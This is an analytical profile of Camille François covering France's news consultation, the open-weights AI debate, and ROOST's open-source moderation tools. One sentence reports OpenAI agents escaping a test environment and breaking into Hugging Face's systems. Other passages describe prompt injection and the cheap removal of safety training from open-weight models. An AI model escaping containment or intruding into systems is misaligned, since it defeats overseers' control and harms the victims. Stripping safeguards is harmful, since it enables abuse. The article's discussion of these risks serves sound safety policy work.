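François had a commercial interest in the subject, as she was an executive at Niantic, an augmented-reality company, throughout the inquiry. The ministry disclosed this without naming the company, while the report's note on its authors identifies her only as a Columbia researcher. The report mentions Niantic among the companies that favour augmented over virtual reality, some of which criticise virtual reality as isolating. Its proposals mostly favour French firms and public bodies, and none is obviously designed to help Niantic, but the note should have included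 her job there.

### The États généraux de l'information

In 2023, President Macron launched the États généraux de l'information, a national consultation on news, technology and democracy. François's biographies differ on her role. Columbia SIPA says she co-chaired it, the Berkman Klein Center says Macron appointed her to lead it, and the French-American Foundation says he appointed her to "help steer" it.

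French official records support the last version. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2023), Bruno Lasserre, a former vice-president of the Conseil d'État, told deputies that he chaired a steering committee of five, including François. The final report, the États généraux de l'information's *Protéger et développer le droit à l'information* (2024), lists Bruno Patino, the head of the broadcaster Arte, as Lasserre's successor and François as a member. The committee organised the consultation and was responsible for its independence, which some politicians doubted. Caroline Parmentier, a deputy from the far-right Rassemblement National, said that several members had called on people to vote for Macron, though she didn't name them.

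The consultation lasted nine months and included 174 hearings, 22 regional events and an online exercise with about 4,000 participants. François's most distinctive contribution was a research laboratory on AI and democracy, which she ran with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-founded the news site Rappler. In October 2023, Columbia's Institute of Global Politics announced the lab and its partner, Sciences Po, in *SIPA's IGP to Participate in President Macron's Landmark Commission on Information* (2023). François wanted to close a "knowledge gap" between experts on democratic theory and AI developers. Academics, journalists, technologists and campaigners took part in red team exercises and research seminars.

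The lab made five recommendations in its own chapter of the final report:

- News organisations should have support to develop technology under their own control. Rappler, for example, wanted a chat app for its readers that did not depend on Facebook.
- Publishers should have better legal and collective means of defending their work against AI companies that reuse it.
- Platforms should have stronger duties to deal with hateful content, especially attacks on journalists, and with campaigns to manipulate public debate.
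- Reliable safety and moderation tools should be available as open-source software that outsiders can check.
- Governments should support open-source AI and AI in the public interest.

The argument for open-source safety tools was partly about competition. Any app that carries users' posts needs moderation to comply with European law and to get into Apple's and Google's app stores. But the tools are often secret and expensive, and large platforms often buy the companies that make them, then withdraw the products. A newcomer struggles to meet requirements that an established platform can easily afford to meet. François had seen at Niantic how much even a successful games company depended on outside suppliers, and she later founded ROOST to provide free alternatives.

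The lab's case for open-source AI rested on diversity. It argued that if a few Silicon Valley companies controlled all the important models, news organisations and citizens would have to accept a "monoculture". Columbia News' *Navigating Generative AI and its Impact on the Future of Public Discourse* reports that François had used the same word at a Columbia panel, where she said she was interested in models that prioritise other languages and cultures.

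Jain (2024), in *États Généraux de l'Information Report on AI and Democracy is Released*, an article for Columbia's institute, credits the lab with a "pivotal role" in the recommendations on new technology. That seems generous, because the lab's ideas appear in the official report mostly in the lab's own chapter. None of the steering committee's own 15 proposals calls for open-source safety tools or support for open-source AI. The closest is a right to "pluralism of algorithms", which would let users choose among recommendation systems from different providers.

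### From lecturer to professor of practice

François was a lecturer at SIPA by February 2022, while working at Niantic, and the French-American Foundation says she taught trust and safety there. In January 2024, she led an event on AI and elections at the Institute of Global Politics (Campos, 2024, *Exploring the Threat of AI to Electoral Integrity*). That June, SIPA Magazine's *New Faculty and Research Scholars 2024–25* (2024) listed her among the school's new teaching faculty. She taught a new course that academic year, according to SIPA Magazine (2024).

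Universities generally use the title "professor of practice" for people they hire to teach because of their professional experience, usually outside the tenure track. A doctorate may help but isn't always necessary. Columbia SIPA, for example, preferred but did not require a PhD in its advertisement for another such post, *Professor in the Practice of International and Public Affairs*.

Columbia has listed François under two different ranks. Jain called her an associate professor in October 2024, as did Columbia SIPA when it announced ROOST in February 2025. Her faculty page now gives her rank as assistant professor, and the Institute of Global Politics used that rank in August 2026, so it is probably the current one. The reason for the change is unclear.

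The same faculty page lists a PhD in geopolitics from the Institut Français de Géopolitique at Université Paris 8, with the placeholder "add year" instead of a date. An older biography from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, written while she worked at Niantic, calls her a PhD candidate, which suggests she finished later. The title, date and argument of her thesis could not be found. The World Economic Forum also named her a Young Global Leader, and the French-American Foundation named her a Young Leader.

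François and Ressa now lead the institute's Technology & Democracy Initiative. According to *Technology & Democracy Initiative*, from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, the program's research on online harms covers AI and democracy, information integrity, child safety and gender-based violence involving technology. In one new project, on toys that contain AI, the researchers plan to survey the market and existing studies, work out how to divide responsibilities between toy manufacturers and AI companies, and propose safeguards for children.

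## What has she argued and built on open AI and safety tools?

In October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, François worked with Mark Surman and Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla to draft an open letter defending openness in AI, according to *Openness as Antidote* (2026), from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics (IGP). Much of the argument concerned open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which are the numbers learned in training, then run the models on their own machines and train them further.

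According to Mozilla's *ROOST*, several governments and large AI companies were then proposing limits on open models. That July, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Some researchers favoured "structured access", in which a developer first offers a model only through its own service, watches for problems, and releases the weights only after an audit, if at all.

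Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* has 1,821 signatures, and François's is the first. The signatories acknowledged that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison". The letter is short and cites no evidence. Its signatories included people from Meta and Mistral, which release open-weight models and had a commercial interest in the outcome. The signatories disagreed about how developers should release models. They all rejected the idea that tight proprietary control was the *only* safe path, but this is a weaker position than arguing that every model should be open.

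### What "open" means for an AI model

In February 2024, Mozilla and IGP brought together more than 40 people for the first Columbia Convening, to work out what "open" should mean in AI. The resulting 16-author paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), explains why the definition of open-source software is hard to apply to AI. A programmer changes a program by editing its source code, but an AI model has no exact equivalent. Some developers regard the training data as the source, while others point out that they can modify a model without it. Deleting a document from the training data also doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it.

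Their framework has three parts:

- The model consists of datasets, code and weights. Each divides further, so the code for training a model is separate from the code for running it.
- The system includes the model, the infrastructure beneath it (such as chips and storage) and the product built on top (such as the interface, standing instructions and usage logs).
- Documentation, safeguards and licensing are attributes that can attach to any component. A dataset and a set of weights may have different licences, for example.

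Suppose a company lets anyone download a chatbot's weights but doesn't disclose the training data, and the licence forbids commercial use. A newspaper wants to turn the model into an assistant for people who read Basque.

| Component or attribute | What the company offers | What the newspaper can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Free download | Run the model privately and train it further on Basque articles |
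| Code for running the model | Published | Connect the model to its own website |
| Training data | Undisclosed | Test the model for bias, but not trace the bias to its source or rebuild the model |
| Licence | No commercial use | Experiment, but not sell the assistant to subscribers |
| Product | None | Build its own interface and add its own content filter |

The label "open" or "closed" would leave out most of what the newspaper needs to know about this model. On one six-level scale of access that the paper reviews, the model would be "downloadable", one step below fully open. The Open Source Initiative, which treats openness as a yes-or-no question, would probably reject the model because of its licence, as it did Meta's Llama 2.

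Basdevant and colleagues list 15 possible reasons for openness, and a release can serve some but not others. The newspaper, for instance, escapes dependence on a supplier, but scientists still can't reproduce the model. The framework describes these differences without setting a required level of openness, an omission that Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* (2026) presents as deliberate. The framework's descriptions are useful for writing a precise rule, but they don't help a regulator decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, published a version of the framework in 2026.

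### The case that openness aids safety

More than 45 people took part in the second convening, in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, and its six-week preparatory programme. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue that openness aids safety in several practical ways. Researchers who have a model's weights can study what happens inside it. With a safety filter's probability scores, they can measure how much abuse it catches at different thresholds, which they can't do if a company's service returns only a verdict. Developers who host their own safety tools avoid surprises when a supplier changes a model.

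The paper lists several gaps. Few safety tests cover languages other than English, or images and sound. Defences are weak against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material such as a web page so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. The people most affected by AI harms have little say in the design of safeguards. The participants found no open benchmark for testing a model's child safety, partly because laws on possessing CSAM make it hard to share data.

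They set five research priorities:

- Find the points in an AI system's development where affected communities can usefully contribute.
- Build safety classifiers that developers can adapt to their own rules and use on more than text.
- Map the safety tools available for open systems and identify the gaps.
- Define AI agents clearly and work out what they need to operate safely.
- Study harms that governments and large companies tend to leave out of their definitions of safety, such as those from military use and policing.

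The paper mostly covers mistakes by well-meaning developers and misuse by people with little skill, and leaves attacks by highly capable adversaries for separate discussion. That scope is reasonable for a developer guide, but the strongest objections to open weights concern determined attackers.

François is second author of the first paper and first author of the second, and her co-authors include employees of Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. Neither paper identifies who wrote which argument, so some of the opinions in them may not be hers. In two posts for ROOST that she signed alone, she argues for open safety tools but takes no position on whether companies should release their most capable models.

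### The dispute over open weights

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues had argued for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published a month before the letter. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, close accounts and repair safeguards. Once it releases the weights, it can't recall the copies. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to comply with dangerous requests that the developer trained it to refuse.

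A paper that François herself co-authored supports much of this. In an appendix on debated topics, Basdevant and colleagues report that attackers can undo current safety training very cheaply once a model's weights are public. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, already hosts thousands of versions with their guardrails deliberately removed. According to Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2025), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, openness also carries political risks, because technology giants can use it to entrench their power and a country's adversaries can use it to save years of work and billions of dollars.

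One reply is that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what people can already do with closed models and older technology. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of both convening papers, developed a test for this with Rishi Bommasani and others. An analyst specifies the threat, examines the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open weights add to the risk, asks how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty. Phishing, for example, predates language models, and email filters already catch much of it, so an open model that writes phishing emails may add little risk. A model that gave an amateur new help with a biological weapon would add more. In early 2024, Kapoor and his colleagues found evidence of added risk lacking in many of the cases they examined, but missing evidence about older models is only limited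 reassurance about much stronger ones.

Open-weight models catch up with the abilities of closed ones in a few months, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers should decide whether to release weights. This short gap weakens the case for purely national restrictions, because users can soon download a similar model from abroad. It also gives defenders little time to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model.

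The other main reply is that safety depends on the whole system, so it can't be judged from the model alone. When someone asks a model to write an email from a bank, the request usually doesn't show whether they are a bank employee or a fraudster. The email provider can see that the sender is new and has written to ten thousand strangers. This is a good argument for building safeguards around models. It works less well when the output itself is harmful, as Basdevant and colleagues acknowledge is the case for sexual images made without the subject's consent. It also works only if whoever builds the system wants safeguards, and a criminal who downloads the weights doesn't want them.

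In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, replies to Amodei that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. He overstates the second claim, since a fraudster can buy a subscription like anyone else. He makes a stronger point that many developers of powerful open models are outside the US government's reach.

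Supporters of openness got a better example in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Columbia IGP, Hugging Face couldn't contain the intrusion with closed American models and used a Chinese open-weight model to help. The incident shows that defenders sometimes need a model they control, though one incident can't settle the balance of risks.

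Openness can also fail to deliver its benefits. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, criticise frameworks that cover which components are available but not who will use them and under what conditions. They imagine a model for a minority dialect whose developers release everything, but whose intended users lack the money, skills or legal freedom to adapt it. They cite the Columbia framework without singling it out for criticism. The framework does mention the cost of hardware, but a completed version of the table above would not show whether the Basque newspaper could afford an engineer.

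*Beyond the Binary* proposes a compromise in which developers may release more capable models only after demonstrating that those models are safe. This fits the evidence better than a general presumption for or against release, though someone would still have to decide what counts as demonstrating safety.

### How ROOST began

Much of the case for openness depends on safeguards that small developers can obtain, and François founded ROOST to supply them. The Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* had already concluded in June 2023 that routine trust and safety functions were ready for open-source tools.

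ROOST grew out of research at Columbia that Mozilla supported with a small seed grant. The second convening helped shape its priorities. François launched it as an independent nonprofit at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, with $28 million in initial funding. In *Launching ROOST*, she names Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox as founding partners, along with philanthropies including the Knight Foundation and organisations connected to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. She describes ROOST as a response to "a market failure around safety technology". Discord had experienced this failure when it lost access to Smyte, a safety product it relied on. According to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*, ROOST's partners agreed to use the tools and contribute code.

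### One reported post

ROOST divides safety work into detection, investigation, review and enforcement (DIRE). In *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, Blaede and Bertucio illustrate this with an imaginary service that bans cats. Detection finds cat photos, investigation looks for patterns among the people spreading them, review settles the doubtful cases, and enforcement suspends or bans those responsible.

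Suppose a user of a small chat app reports a message that offers $400 a day for working at home to anyone who first pays a $30 fee. At the detection stage, the app can send the message to gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety classifier from OpenAI that ROOST helped release in 2025. The model takes the app's written policy and the message as input and reasons about whether the message breaks the policy. If the app bans job offers that demand payment, the model should flag this one. When the app's staff rewrite the policy, the model can apply the new version at once, whereas a conventional classifier learns one set of rules in training and usually has to be retrained when they change.

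An investigator then turns to Osprey, a rules engine that Discord built and donated. Osprey processes a stream of events such as sign-ups and messages. She searches these events and finds that 60 accounts less than a day old have sent the same offer. She writes a rule to flag any new account that messages more than 20 strangers in an hour, and Osprey applies it to events as they arrive. The rule will catch the next batch of accounts even if the fraudsters reword the offer, because it tests behaviour, the "B" in François's ABC framework.

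The original report goes to Coop, a review console, which puts it in a queue for suspected fraud. A moderator sees the surrounding conversation and the sender's history, and confirms the violation. Coop then triggers whatever action the app has set up, such as suspending the account, and records the decision. If the message had contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the moderator could have reported it from Coop to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearinghouse to which US law requires online services to send such reports.

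The app's engineers would have to do some of the work of connecting these tools. In May, ROOST's project roadmap (2026) still listed the feedback loop between Coop and Osprey as planned. Changing an Osprey rule also meant editing files on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which slowed down analysts who weren't used to it.

How reliably a model applies written rules is also uncertain. In October 2026, ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* invited people to a workshop to test several open models on participants' own policies and see what happens when a rule is ambiguous or two reasonable people would read it differently. A ban on "misleading job offers" would be much harder to apply than a ban on upfront fees.

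### From Cove to Coop

Coop began as Cove, a commercial moderation product whose customers included the software company Notion. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025. Cove's engineers had designed it as a service they would run for customers, so ROOST spent several months rebuilding it for organisations to run themselves. According to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), the first release came in February 2026, and version 1.0 followed in June with added tools for matching known images.

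On 9 November 2026, the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its registry of more than 250 projects, which also includes Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap. Governments and UN agencies use the registry to find open technology. The alliance checks matters such as licensing, documentation, ownership and privacy, so the listing is independent confirmation that Coop meets a standard for openness and responsible design, though it doesn't measure how much abuse Coop's users catch.

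### Who uses the tools?

ROOST lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey. Discord built the software, so its use by Bluesky and Matrix is better evidence that it is useful elsewhere. According to the roadmap, organisations such as Bluesky run it at a scale of about 100 million events a day.

The most detailed evidence for Coop concerns Kyodo, a messaging app with six reviewers. According to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), Kyodo pays $260 a month to run Coop, 60% less than unspecified alternatives. In one week its team reviewed about 5,600 cases, and in under two weeks it sent 19 reports to NCMEC. Kyodo previously filed all such reports by hand.

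These figures come from ROOST and its satisfied user, and are incomplete. The $260 covers servers but not the reviewers' pay or the engineers' time. ROOST says the 19 threats would otherwise have gone undetected, but gives no count from the old system for comparison. The number of reports is also a poor measure of their quality. In 2024, more than 8% of the technology industry's reports to NCMEC contained too little information to identify where the offence occurred or which police force should receive them. ROOST arranged a working session between Kyodo and NCMEC to improve report quality.

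ROOST's most striking figure is a 95% cut in a safety team's costs, but it comes from an unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users, and nobody outside can check it. A full count of Coop's adopters may be impossible because anyone can run it without telling ROOST. The evidence so far shows that some services find the tools worth using, but not how widely the tools have spread or whether people on those services are safer.

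### Dependence on large companies

François wrote in her launch letter that ROOST "is not a corporate membership organization". It is a charity with philanthropic and corporate funders, but it also relies on large companies for technology. OpenAI supplied gpt-oss-safeguard, Discord supplied Osprey, and Coop connects to detection tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Roblox was to co-chair the technical advisory committee. As of May 2026, ROOST had not yet hired full-time engineers for its development team and had decided not to create new detection technology itself.

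Open code limits the damage if a partner leaves because users can keep running and modifying their copies, a protection they don't have with a service that a company controls. At the end of 2025, François wrote in *ROOST in Review* (2025) that some of the most urgently needed open tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable.

A new classifier from OpenAI fills part of that gap but is not fully open. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that the classifier could detect previously unidentified CSAM. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that OpenAI offers it free, but only to organisations that apply and are approved. Applicants must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, and Coop lets them do both. The restriction is sensible because offenders with unrestricted access could test images until they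 found ones that escaped detection. Still, OpenAI decides who gets the classifier, which would count as gated access under the Columbia framework.

OpenAI also published a model card, a document describing how the classifier performs and where it is weak. François had called for such cards earlier in 2026 in an article with Vinay Rao of ROOST and three other researchers. According to the card, the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. OpenAI also warns that precision, the share of flagged images that really are abusive, may be very different in real use.

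Abusive images are rare among ordinary uploads, so even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the images it flags. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. In a test set that was half abusive and half innocent, about 99.9% of its flags would be correct. But if only 100 of 10 million uploads were abusive, it would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. A small platform that reported every flag automatically would accuse thousands of innocent people and overwhelm investigators.

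The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group that supports ROOST, warned in its partner statement that wider access to detection tools makes it more urgent to discuss how people use them. ROOST has since begun research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. In June, Mila (2026), an AI research institute in Montreal, announced a partnership with ROOST to develop open safeguards that detect chatbot conversations encouraging young people to harm themselves and direct those users to support.
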